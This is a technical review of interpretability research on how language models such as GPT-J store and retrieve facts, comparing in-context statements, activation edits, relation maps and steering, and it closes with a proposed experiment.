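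$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}) = D(\beta W\mathbf{h} + b)$$

Different maps extract different facts from the same vector. When GPT-J processed "Bill Bradley was a", about the former US senator, one map extracted the sport he had played and another extracted his university. An older method, the logit lens, decodes the vector without a map, so it mainly shows which word the model is about to produce.

To find out what happens to a stored fact when the model repeats a false one, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues used two kinds of prompt, with 11,891 of each. GPT-J would have answered all of them correctly without the distraction. A repetition prompt states twice that the capital city of England is Oslo and then starts the sentence a third time. An instruction prompt states the falsehood and adds "Repeat exactly". The lens reads the vector at the last mention of the subject, in this case "England".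 The table shows how often the true object came first, in the top two or in the top three, in percent:

| | First | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J's own answer, repetition | 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Attribute lens, repetition | 54 | 65 | 71 |
| GPT-J's own answer, instruction | 3 | 17 | 25 |
| Attribute lens, instruction | 63 | 73 | 78 |

The result depends on reading the vector at the last mention of "England", because the first mention comes before "Oslo" and the false statement can't affect its vector. Even at the last mention, which comes after the statement, the lens still ranks London first more than half the time. This suggests that the stored fact usually remains in the subject's vector while the model outputs something else.

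The lens probably misses some cases where the fact survives. Without any distraction, the relation maps matched GPT-J's answer 59% of the time, averaged over all relations, which is close to the lens scores of 54% and 63%. The averages aren't strictly comparable, because some relations have far more prompts than others, but many of the misses are probably ordinary errors in the maps.

On repetition prompts, the true object was GPT-J's second most likely prediction about 31% of the time. So the stored fact often reaches the end of the prompt, but the copied word gets a higher probability there. This is consistent with some heads copying the stated object while other parts of the model recall the stored one.

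The test doesn't show whether the vector also encodes the false fact. The scores count only the true object, so Oslo might often rank second, or first when London doesn't. The map might also fail to detect Oslo. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues built the maps from true facts that GPT-J had learned in training, and the model may use other directions to encode what it has just read.

Repeating a sentence is also easier than using the fact it states. A model told to "Repeat exactly" can copy "Oslo" without treating Oslo as the capital for any other purpose. An in-context edit has to work when the question is reworded, and the distraction prompts don't test that.

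### REMEDI as a probe for the new fact

REMEDI normally turns a phrase into a vector and adds it to the subject representation. Hernandez, Li and Andreas also use the vector as a probe, a tool for reading information from activations. They can use it to look for the new fact as well as the old one. They take the dot product of the vector and the unedited subject representation. The dot product is large if the two point in similar directions.

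One of their prompts states that London Bridge is in Arizona and then asks where to travel to cross it. REMEDI supplies one direction for "is located in Arizona" and another for "is located in London". The probe predicts that GPT-J will ignore the prompt if

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{entity}} \cdot \mathbf{d}_{\text{London}} > \mathbf{h}_{\text{entity}} \cdot \mathbf{d}_{\text{Arizona}}$$

Hernandez, Li and Andreas trained REMEDI only on prompts that did not state the new fact. If REMEDI's directions still predict whether GPT-J will use a fact in the prompt, the model may encode stored facts and facts from the prompt in a similar way.

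They report two scores for the predictions. Let TP be the number of failures the probe predicts correctly, FP its false alarms, FN the failures it misses, and TN the successes it predicts correctly. The two scores are

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$$\phi = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The φ coefficient is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here the prediction and the outcome. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. F1 doesn't use true negatives, so the score for guessing depends on how common failures are. Suppose someone predicts failures on 100 prompts by tossing a coin. If the model fails on 50 of them, all four expected counts are 25, and F1 is 0.50. If it fails on only 20, the expected counts are 10 true positives, 10 false negatives and 40 false positives, so F1 drops to 0.29, while φ is 0 in both cases.

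These are the results for GPT-J when the prompt states a new fact:

| Method | F1 | φ |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute vectors without REMEDI's transformation | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Probe trained on true facts | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Probe trained on the model's own answers | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| REMEDI | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| REMEDI on a GPT-J with random weights | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Classifier trained on labelled failures | 0.94 | 0.93 |

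The model with random weights has a higher F1 than the real one. This is probably because a random model prefers each object about half the time, so about half its answers count as failures and guessing gives an F1 of about 0.50. The real GPT-J failed to use the new fact in only about 20% of cases when Hernandez, Li and Andreas tested the prompt on CounterFact. The φ scores avoid this problem, and REMEDI's is higher than the random model's.

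A φ of 0.24 is still weak. If GPT-J failed on 20 of 100 prompts, a probe using REMEDI's two scores would flag about 37 prompts, but only about 12 of those would be real failures, and it would miss the other eight. The classifier trained on labelled failures did far better, so most of what predicts a failure lies outside REMEDI's directions.

The result also doesn't carry over well to other models. With a new fact in the prompt, φ was 0.01 in GPT-2 XL, which is no better than guessing, and 0.07 in Llama-2-13B, which is barely better. Hernandez, Li and Andreas nevertheless write that the probe transfers effectively to such prompts in all three models.

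Even in GPT-J, the probe might succeed without detecting the new fact. The model stores some facts more firmly than others, and if it strongly associates the bridge with London, it is more likely to ignore a sentence about Arizona. The probe could detect the strength of the London association even if the sentence left the vector unchanged. Comparing each subject's score with and without the sentence would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

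### How both findings can hold

The lens and the probe give compatible results if the subject's vector contains a strong trace of the stored fact and a weaker trace of the new one. The lens would then usually rank London first. The relative strength of the two traces would only weakly predict the model's answer, because the heads that copy from the prompt can bypass the subject's vector.

The stored fact can also weaken while still ranking first. In the models that Paraselli and colleagues tested, a false statement in the prompt weakened the MLPs' usual recall at the subject's tokens. The lens might not show this, because it gives a ranking and London can stay first with a smaller lead over other cities.

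Another experiment by Hernandez, Li and Andreas tests how much a statement changes the model's broader representation of its subject. They gave everyday nouns new features, such as an olive being made of metal, and checked whether GPT-J also raised the probability of related features, such as being shiny. Stating the new feature in the prompt raised that probability by 0.4 percentage points on average, while a REMEDI edit raised it by 7.1 points.

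REMEDI's training for this task directly rewarded it for making related features more probable, which partly explains the gap between the edit and the statement. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the statement barely changes the representation of an olive. The correlation between GPT-J's probabilities and human judgments of which features go together rose from 0.11 to 0.16 with the statement and to 0.29 with the edit, which is still only loose agreement.

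### Tracing the subject when the prompt contains the answer

Causal tracing, which restores single vectors in a run with noisy input, tests more directly whether the model still uses the subject's vector. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) used it in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, with and without a short passage that contained the answer. In Llama-2-7B, restoring the MLP output at the last subject token raised the answer's probability by 0.2 without the passage but by only 0.0375 with it.

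That comparison used 50 prompts. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, extended it to over 1,200 prompts and found larger drops, about tenfold in Llama-2-7B and 35-fold in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights. Both papers conclude that models take the shortcut of answering from the passage and make minimal use of stored knowledge.

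The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the two conditions used different noise. Wadhwa and colleagues corrupted only the subject when there was no passage, but corrupted the whole passage as well when there was one, because the model could otherwise have copied the answer from it. Restoring one vector at the subject doesn't repair the corrupted passage, and the remaining noise could hide a contribution the subject would normally make.

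Both teams also blocked attention from the end of the question to its subject, which involves no noise. With the passage present, the probability of the answer fell by less than 5%. Ghosh and colleagues report drops of 20% in Llama-2-7B and 25% in Phi-2 without the passage. This is better evidence that the model depends less on the subject when the prompt contains the answer.

It still doesn't show that recall has stopped. The passages stated true facts, so the model could get the answer from either the passage or its weights, and blocking one would do little harm while the other remained. A passage that stated a false fact would distinguish the two sources. If blocking the subject then made the false answer more probable, the stored fact must still have been competing with it.

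With the true passages, an attention-based measure of contribution to the final token was higher for the answer's token in the passage than for the subject in both models, at 7.1 against 5.6 in Llama-2-7B and 20.9 against 10.7 in Phi-2. A word in the prompt can therefore contribute to the final token directly, without first changing the subject's vector.

### Similar attention patterns after prompts and weight edits

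In the attribution study behind MEGA, attention in the middle and later layers did the most to promote the new object at the last token, both after IKE and after weight edits. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that edited facts follow broadly similar routes through the model, whichever method is used.

The comparison used about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method and included only facts the unedited model already answered correctly. MLPs barely promoted the new object in GPT-2 XL but promoted it modestly in Llama-2-7B. For IKE, Cao and colleagues took their measurements at the end of a much longer prompt that included demonstrations, so some of the change may come from the demonstrations rather than the new fact.

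A similar pattern at the last token is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it may seem, because only attention can bring the new object there. After a ROME edit, attention has to carry the object from "Davis", but after an in-context edit, it may carry it from the word "guitar" in the first sentence. The attribution score doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it measures what attention adds and not which token it comes from.

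An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by running the model on "Miles Davis plays the guitar. Miles Davis plays the", saving the vector at the second "Davis", and inserting it into a run that contains only "Miles Davis plays the". If the model then answered "guitar", the first sentence must have added the new fact to the subject representation. If it answered "trumpet", a "guitar" answer to the full prompt was probably copied from the first sentence. The oracle test for relation maps uses this kind of substitution, but with a vector from a different musician. None of these papers reports the version with a false statement.

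### Does the prompt shrink the stored signal or add to it?

A false statement could lower the score of the right answer without removing any information about it. In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) describe two ways this could happen and test them on Qwen-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. They took 300 questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, and added text that presented a wrong answer as correct. They kept only the cases in which the model first answered correctly and then switched to the wrong answer.

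They measured the change at the last token of the prompt. If **x** is the original vector there and Δ is what the misleading text adds, the new vector is **x** + Δ. Before choosing a word, the model rescales its final vector to a standard length. The score of the right answer is therefore roughly

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert}$$

where **w** is the direction the model uses to score that answer.

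The first possibility is dilution. If Δ is large and at right angles to everything already in **x**, the vector grows longer. Rescaling then shrinks the part that supports the right answer, multiplying it by the ratio of the old length to the new one. Zhang and Lin found average ratios of 0.978 in Llama, 1.01 in Qwen and 1.06 in GLM. The Llama ratio lowers the score by only about 2%, though they count it as significant dilution. The scores often fell from strongly positive to near zero or below, so dilution can't be the main cause in any of the three models.

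The second possibility is that Δ turns the vector away from the right answer. A cosine of −1 between Δ and **w** would mean that the misleading text directly subtracts the right answer, and a cosine of 0 would mean that they are at right angles. The average cosine was −0.060 in Llama, −0.115 in Qwen and −0.146 in GLM. Zhang and Lin conclude that the text pushes the vector sideways, and that the model therefore only simulates accepting the new claim while its stored knowledge stays intact.

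Most of the change is at right angles to **w**, but the small part that points against **w** matters more than this description suggests. If Δ were exactly at right angles to **w** and the vector kept its length, the right answer's score wouldn't change. In Zhang and Lin's regression, the cosine explains 90% of the variation in how far the score fell in Qwen and 87% in GLM. The cosines are also farther from zero than they look. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, and even Llama's −0.060 is nearly four times that.

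The nearly constant length also means that the misleading text replaces part of the original vector **x** at the last token. Adding a vector at right angles to **x** always makes the result longer, so Δ has to cancel part of **x** for the length to stay the same. For example, a vector that changes from (5, 0) to (3, 4) still has length 5, but its first number has dropped from 5 to 3. The part removed may not be the stored fact, because **x** contains much else.

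The last token is also the wrong place to check whether stored knowledge is intact. The lens results suggest that a fact can remain at the subject's name regardless of what happens at the end of the prompt, but Zhang and Lin didn't measure there. If the models answered with option letters, as is common on multiple-choice tests, **w** is the direction for a letter such as "B" and has little to do with how the model represents the fact.

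### Can a prompt and an edit produce the same state?

Any prompt can be described as an activation edit. *Steer Like the LLM* describes an instruction this way, as the difference in activations between a run with the instruction and a run without it. If the added text comes first, it also changes the activations at the tokens of the original prompt. In the running example, a sentence about the guitar will almost certainly change the vector at the second "Davis", but it is uncertain whether that change contains the new fact.

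The paper defines the difference in two ways. The first compares two complete runs, so the difference at any layer includes the prompt's effects in that layer and all earlier ones. The second isolates a single layer's contribution. It starts from activations that the prompt has already changed, but replaces those of the added text with activations from a run without the instruction, so that this layer can't read the instruction itself. The paper applies both measures to instructions about behaviour. Applied to a false fact, the second could show the layer and token at which "guitar" enters the computation.

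In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt puts a model in exactly the same internal state as editing its activations by steering. They illustrate the result on three models. Intuitively, prompts are made of separate tokens and can produce only certain states, while an experimenter can shift an activation vector by any amount in any direction.

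This rules out an exact match, but two states don't have to be identical to have the same effect. An edited vector at "Davis" might differ from every vector a prompt can produce and still lead later layers to "guitar" in the usual way. Mishra and colleagues conclude that how easily a model can be steered is poor evidence of how easily a prompt could make it do the same thing.

### Context as evidence and steering as a prior

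Prompts and edits could also have equivalent effects on the model's answers, even if they change different vectors. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose a Bayesian account of this kind in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, the probability of a claim before any evidence, and adjusts it as evidence comes in. Bigelow and colleagues treat examples in the prompt as evidence and activation steering as a change to the prior.

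Let $c$ be a concept, such as a certain personality, and $c'$ its absence. After the model has read a context $x$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds in favour of $c$. The first term on the right is the prior and the second is the evidence.

If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Earlier studies found that models gain less from each further example, so Bigelow and colleagues use a power of N below 1. For steering, they assume that the model represents the concept as a direction. Adding m times that direction then shifts the log odds by a fixed amount for each unit of m, whatever the prompt contains. The full formula is

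$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the model's initial leaning, $a$ is the effect of steering, and γ and α determine how quickly evidence accumulates. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, so the behaviour can change abruptly after a long stretch in which more examples seem to do little. The two sides are even when the log odds are zero, which happens at

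$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With made-up values of $b = -6$, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, an unsteered model needs 36 examples to reach even odds of showing the new behaviour. The probability is 12% after 16 examples and 88% after 64. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers the number of examples needed from 36 to 16.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 yes-or-no questions with answers that fitted the persona, then asked it a new one. They computed steering vectors from the difference between average activations in two contrasting sets of examples. They fitted the four parameters to the model's average behaviour at some steering strengths and predicted its behaviour at others. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.98 for behaviour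 and 0.97 for the crossover points.

The formula worked about as well on Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, although the largest model needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The correlation was lower, 0.87, for traits the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science. Bigelow and colleagues also tried a task in which the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news, where the correlation was 0.96.

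These correlations are impressive but partly expected, because most of the steering strengths held out for testing lie between strengths used for fitting, and a smooth curve can easily fill such gaps. Bigelow and colleagues also report limits to the account. Very strong steering pushed the models' answers towards chance, even after many examples, and steering had no clear effect in one model, Phi-4-mini.

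The formula describes behaviour, so it can be right even if prompting and steering work differently inside the model. The log odds of "yes" against "no" are the difference between the scores of the two words. Two separate mechanisms that each add to that difference would fit the formula as well as a single shared one. For example, an attention head that copies "guitar" from the prompt and an edit to Davis's vector could both add to the difference without changing the same representation.

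A side experiment in the paper gives a reason to doubt that examples in the prompt change the model internally in the same way as steering. Bigelow and colleagues computed new steering vectors from prompts that already contained examples. The direction changed sharply after the first example, and the new vectors had weaker effects than the original when scaled to the same length. If examples moved the model along the original steering direction, one might expect that direction to stay useful. They call the result counterintuitive and do not explain it.

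They did not test the account on facts, which would differ from personas. Their formula treats a persona as either present or absent, but an edit could name any of dozens of instruments as the one Miles Davis played. An in-context edit also usually states the new fact only once, so there is little accumulation of evidence to measure. The recent models in Jeripity Venkata's study nearly always accepted a single false sentence, so their crossover point would be below one statement.

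Some findings about facts fit the account. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a claim made models more likely to use it, as expected if each statement counted as evidence. Firmly stored facts would have a strongly negative $b$ and need more evidence to override. To test the account properly, one could repeat "Miles Davis plays the guitar" a varying number of times while applying an edit of varying strength at "Davis". If the account extends to facts, a stronger edit should reduce the number of repetitions needed by the amount the formula predicts.

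## What does the comparison show about how relations are represented?

For some relations, a relation map gives nearly the same answers as the model. For others it almost never does. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues built maps for 47 relations in GPT-J and scored them in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map's top word matches the model's. Causality is the share of edits, made by running the map backwards, that turn the new object into the model's top answer. If D is the step that converts a final vector into word probabilities, the two tests are

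$$\text{faithful:}\quad \arg\max D(\beta W\mathbf{s} + b) = \arg\max D(F(\mathbf{s}, c))$$

$$\text{causal:}\quad \arg\max D(F(\mathbf{s} + \Delta\mathbf{s}, c)) = o^*$$

They report robust maps for 48% of the relations. That figure seems to count maps with a faithfulness above 60%, because 22 of the 46 relations in their full list of results pass that mark, while 31 pass 50%. The table shows some of the scores, in percent:

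| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality | Different objects in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital city | 88 | 99 | 24 |
| Athlete's sport | 76 | 94 | 5 |
| Musician's instrument | 59 | 76 | 6 |
| Star's constellation | 41 | 27 | 31 |
| Company's headquarters | 21 | 49 | 163 |
| Person's father | 7 | 28 | 968 |
| Company's CEO | 6 | 31 | 287 |

No linear method in the paper exceeded 6% on company CEOs, including linear regression and a method that adds the same vector to every subject. Yet GPT-J named the right CEO for 69 companies, or about 90 by the count in the paper's appendix. Changing the layer or the examples didn't help. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues infer that the model finds CEOs in a more complicated, non-linear way. They suggest there may be too many possible names to encode linearly at a single layer.

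### What a successful edit shows

Relations with faithful maps also tend to be easy to edit. The correlation between faithfulness and causality, the editing score, is 0.84 in GPT-J and about the same in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. But part of this agreement comes from tuning. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues chose β, the factor that makes the map steeper, to make the two scores agree as closely as possible. With β at 1, the correlation is 0.58. It is 0.74 with the tuned β if each relation's settings are chosen for the best faithfulness instead of the best causality.

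Causality is higher than faithfulness for 44 of the 46 relations, and about five times as high for company CEOs. So an edit can succeed even when the map describes the model badly. This is because the faithfulness test replaces the rest of the model with the map, while the causality test uses the map only to find Δ**s**. The model's own layers then turn the edited vector into an answer, however non-linear those layers are.

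Suppose a single number in the subject's vector decided the instrument, and the model answered "trumpet" when it was negative and "guitar" when it was positive. A straight line would describe this sudden switch poorly, but any edit that pushed the number far enough above zero would produce "guitar". For the edit to work, the map only has to get the direction roughly right, and the edits in GPT-J are 2.25 times as long as the map implies. The search for the best layer and rank also favoured causality, because it used that score as its objective.

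Directions that don't come from a relation map can also produce successful edits. Chanin and colleagues compared their concept vectors, which come from inverted relation maps, with directions from a linear classifier and from averages of subject vectors. In GPT-J, edits succeeded 84% of the time with the inverted maps, 76% with the classifier and 56% with the averages. The higher rate for the inverted maps is some evidence that they capture directions the model uses. But because the classifier's directions also usually worked, a high success rate can't by itself confirm that the model decodes the relation linearly.

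Scores can also be high because both measures check only the first token of the object, and many universities' names start with "University". In Rohweder and colleagues' tests of OLMo-3-7B, the model's answer began with that word for 54 of 91 people. A map can match that first token without containing any information about where a person studied. Checking only the first token doesn't explain the low score for CEOs, because shared first names would raise the score.

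### What a failed map shows

A map can fail because it starts from the wrong layer. GPT-J's maps from athletes to their sports work well from about layer 7 to layer 17, and then faithfulness drops sharply. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues suggest that the later layers replace information about the athlete with information about the next word. To test this, they removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport was the next word after the athlete's name. Faithfulness then kept improving in the late layers, as expected if those layers represent the next word.

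A relation map can also perform poorly because it is estimated from only eight facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* describes linear probes trained on many more. For companies, the probes reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.58 at the best layer, averaged over five models. This score is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. On a separate benchmark built from Wikipedia, the probes ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

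These are averages over several relations, so they don't establish how the model stores CEOs in particular, and a trained probe may also use information that the model ignores. Still, the result makes a linear map's failure weaker evidence that the model stores an attribute non-linearly. The model could store the attribute linearly in the subject's vector and use a non-linear process to read it.

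Classifying each relation as either linear or nonlinear may be too coarse. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition of linearity, in which a linear function of the subject's vector must reproduce the model's probabilities for a set of possible answers. Rohweder and colleagues cite its finding that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the relation.

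### Frequent facts and prominent facts

How often a fact appears in the training data predicts much of the difference between relations. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared in the same training sequence, across the roughly two trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models. They did this for 24 factual relations and built relation maps at eight points during training. The correlation between a relation's average count and its causality was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency and 0.59 for the object's.

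Average causality was above 90% once the subjects and objects of a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. This held whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training. These percentages are probably easier to reach than the ones in the table above, because Merullo and colleagues define a separate "hard" version of causality that requires the new object to be the model's top answer.

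How accurately a model recalls facts doesn't always match how good a map it has for them. With a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the map's causality was only 44%. Stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data. For foods and their countries, causality had reached 65% at one point in training, when the model answered only 42% of questions correctly.

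The study is observational, and frequent relations differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, countries are much discussed, but there are also few of them. Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link with faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B, where the rank correlation was 0.46 for joint appearances and 0.57 for the object's frequency alone.

A method that never uses the relation predicted faithfulness better. To find what a model associates with Miles Davis in particular, the method puts his name and other people's names into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and computes a Jacobian for each of the other people. It applies each Jacobian to the difference between Davis's vector and that person's, then averages the results. The score is how high the answer to the real question ranks in the output. If "trumpet" ranks high and his father's name ranks low, the map for the instrument relation should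 be more faithful than the map for the father relation. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. The simpler logit lens did better in GPT-J, Qwen3-8B and, by a tiny margin, Mistral-7B.

Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a map works when the answer is prominent in the subject's vector before anyone asks for it. On this view, linearity depends more on the subject than on the relation. This plausibly explains why instruments and sports do well, since musicians and athletes are known for them. It explains CEOs less well, because the CEO map's faithfulness was 26 points lower than the prominence score predicted. Rohweder and colleagues attribute that gap to the hundreds of possible answers.

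For individual facts, the prediction is much weaker. The median correlation within a relation was 0.24, and for instruments it was close to zero. One reason is that the model confuses obscure people with better-known ones. For an actor called Barry Sobel, the top associations included "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. An edit to an obscure musician's vector could fail for the same reason, regardless of how the model represents instruments.

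### Maps for different relations overlap

A relation map may also work for relations it wasn't trained on. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) trained maps for many relations and applied each one to the subjects of all the others. The maps for the gender that a model associates with an occupation, a university degree or a character trait were interchangeable, with about 65% accuracy in every combination. The occupation map was more accurate on character traits than the character-trait map was. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as gender or country, and don't encode separate relations.

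The maps also compress well. The separate matrices for 47 relations have about 788 million entries in total. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a tensor network, which builds every map from a shared set of components and needs fewer than a million numbers. The network was more accurate than maps estimated from Jacobians, which averaged 41%, but it seems to have been tested on the same facts it was trained on, which gives it an advantage. On new facts from a larger set of 79 relations, the network scored 42%, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer.

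The conclusion about coarse properties seems too strong for relations in general. Most of the original 47 maps worked best on their own relation, and Christ and colleagues chose the 79 relations so that many would overlap. Some of the overlap is also superficial. For example, the map for a word's first letter works on superlatives, probably because many superlatives start with the same token as the adjectives they come from.

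Rohweder and colleagues found a more specific kind of overlap by swapping matrices between maps. They used 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, such as Australia. The complete map for capitals got 12 of them right, and it still got 12 right when its matrix was replaced with the one from the map for largest cities. The offset alone got none. For 24 athletes, the maps for "plays the sport" and "plays the position" each got 21 right after their matrices were swapped. So the offset largely determines which relation the map computes, and the matrix supplies information about the subject that both relations can use.

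Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they dropped the offset. For word forms such as plurals, the matrix alone matched GPT-J 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the matrix and offset together. For other relations, including factual ones, the figures were 40% and 61%. They didn't test edits.

This matters for editing because the offset cancels out of the formula for Δ**s**, so an edit uses only the matrix, the part that related maps can share. If an experimenter changes Australia's capital to Ottawa by moving Australia's vector towards Canada's, the largest city might also change from Sydney to Toronto. The published causality scores wouldn't show this, since they measure only the relation that the edit targets.

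### A structure that works in both directions

A relation map goes from subject to object, so it says nothing about the reverse question. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, looked for a structure that covers both directions. In a bilinear structure, a matrix M takes both vectors and gives a single score for whether the fact holds:

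$$\mathrm{score}(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{o}) = \mathbf{s}^{\top} M\,\mathbf{o} = \mathbf{o}^{\top} M^{\top}\mathbf{s}$$

The second form is the same score with the two entities swapped. If M represents "husband", its transpose should represent "wife". Multiplying matrices should combine relations, so the product of the matrices for "husband" and "mother" should represent "husband of mother", or "father".

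Kim and colleagues trained models with 206 million weights from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented families. For half the families, they withheld all facts about who was whose father or mother, which the models could work out from the other facts. Models trained without strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, failed on the withheld facts. With stronger weight decay, some models failed and others got nearly all the withheld facts right. In a successful model, the bilinear test reached over 95% accuracy in the middle layers, and the transposed and multiplied matrices behaved as expected.

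They then fine-tuned one layer at a time to change who a woman's husband was. The edit nearly always worked. In the successful models, it usually carried over to the reverse fact and to the children's father, but in the others it almost never did. The peak accuracy of the bilinear test explained 94% of the variation between models in how well edits carried over ($R^2 = 0.939$).

The ordinary relation maps stayed near chance even in the successful model. A model can therefore represent a relation in an orderly way and answer questions about it almost perfectly even when the relation map fails. This is another reason to interpret the failure on CEOs cautiously.

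The result doesn't show that activation edits would carry over in the same way. Kim and colleagues changed weights, which also affect a later question that mentions only the new husband, whereas an edit to the wife's vector has no effect if her name isn't in the prompt. They also haven't shown that large pretrained models have this structure. Meng, Bau and colleagues found that a fact and its reverse need separate edits, which suggests that GPT-2 XL, at least, often lacks it.

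### Reading the four possible outcomes

If GPT-J is told in the prompt that Satya Nadella runs Apple and then names him as Apple's CEO, we learn only that it can produce his name in that sentence. It could have copied the name, so the answer doesn't show how it stores CEOs. The oracle swap, which replaces the whole subject vector with another subject's, shows whether that vector controls the answer. A map edit tests whether a linear approximation is enough to find the right change. The prompt and the map edit can each succeed or fail, which gives four possible outcomes. For most of these, we need the oracle swap or another control to learn much about the relation.

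Both methods will probably work for the sports that athletes play. Map edits succeed 94% of the time in GPT-J, and the bare prefix made the new object more probable than the old one for nearly all CounterFact records. The map is also faithful for this relation, at 76%, which suggests that the model computes the sport from the athlete's vector in a roughly linear way. That conclusion requires ruling out the possibility that any large edit would work. The dataset has only five sports, so an edit that merely disrupts "basketball" has a fair chance of producing the intended replacement. Edits of the same length in random directions, or built from another relation's map, would show how often this happens. The instrument relation needs the same control, since it has only six objects.

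Company CEOs are the most likely case in which only the prompt works. Map edits fail about 69% of the time, while GPT-J could probably copy a new name from the prompt. Those failures don't show that the model decodes CEOs non-linearly unless the oracle swap succeeds. If swapping in Microsoft's vector makes the model output "Nadella", then the vector holds the information and the map fails to capture it. Even then, a better-estimated map should be tried before the relation is called non-linear. If the swap fails too, the model must get the name partly from other tokens or from earlier layers, and the map's failure isn't evidence about linearity. The full results by relation in Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues' paper include scores for the map but not for the oracle.

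Another possibility is that the model has no stored fact to decode. Chanin and colleagues point out that GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood. The tests count such guesses as knowledge, although there is no fact about the individual for a map to decode.

Sometimes an edit may work where a prompt fails. Ministral-3-8B, for instance, usually kept its stored answer when a prompt gave a false country for a building. If a map edit changed the country in the same model, the prompt would have failed because the model did not accept it as a source, not because of how the model represents the relation. The same would hold for a model that ignores a sentence saying Miles Davis plays the guitar but answers "guitar" after an edit. Before drawing this conclusion, the experimenter should add an instruction to use the new fact. The experimenter should also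 ask where Davis was born, because the edit might have replaced him with a generic guitarist.

If neither method works, the most likely reason is a bad test. For example, if the new object is the theorbo, a kind of large lute, GPT-J may hardly ever produce that word after "plays the", whether the fact is in the prompt or in the activations. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a new object that the model already gives for another subject. If both methods still fail but the oracle swap works, the model can produce the object from a subject's vector. In that case the map is poor and the model doesn't answer according to the sentence in the prompt, and these two failures need separate explanations.

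### The missing experiment

An experimenter would run all three interventions on the same facts to separate these explanations. For each relation, the experiment would use pairs of subjects for which the model already answers correctly, such as Miles Davis and Cat Stevens. The prompt would state that Davis plays the guitar, with and without an instruction to use that fact. The map edit and the oracle swap would use the same unfinished sentence without the added statement. Each intervention would count as a success only if the model's top answer was the full name of the new object. The experimenter would choose layers and ranks on a separate set of facts.

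The test would also need questions about other facts. For musicians, these could be birthplace and nationality, and for countries, the largest city alongside the capital. The main hypotheses predict different results:

| How the model gets the object | Prompt | Oracle swap | Map edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly linearly, from the subject's vector | Works | Works | Works about as often as the swap, and other facts stay the same |
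| Non-linearly, from the subject's vector | Works | Works | Often fails |
| Partly from other tokens or earlier layers | Works | Often fails | Often fails |
| From a coarse property that several relations share | Works | Works | Works, but related facts change too |

The prompt column is the same in every row because copying doesn't depend on how the model stores the relation. Prompt success therefore can't distinguish between these hypotheses, but it can be used to exclude facts for which the model doesn't give the new answer even when the prompt states it. The useful measure is how often the map edit works on facts where both the prompt and the swap work. The case for non-linear decoding would be fairly strong if the swap succeeded on 80% of CEOs and the map edit on 31%, but if both succeeded on about 31%, there would be no reason to attribute the failures to the map.

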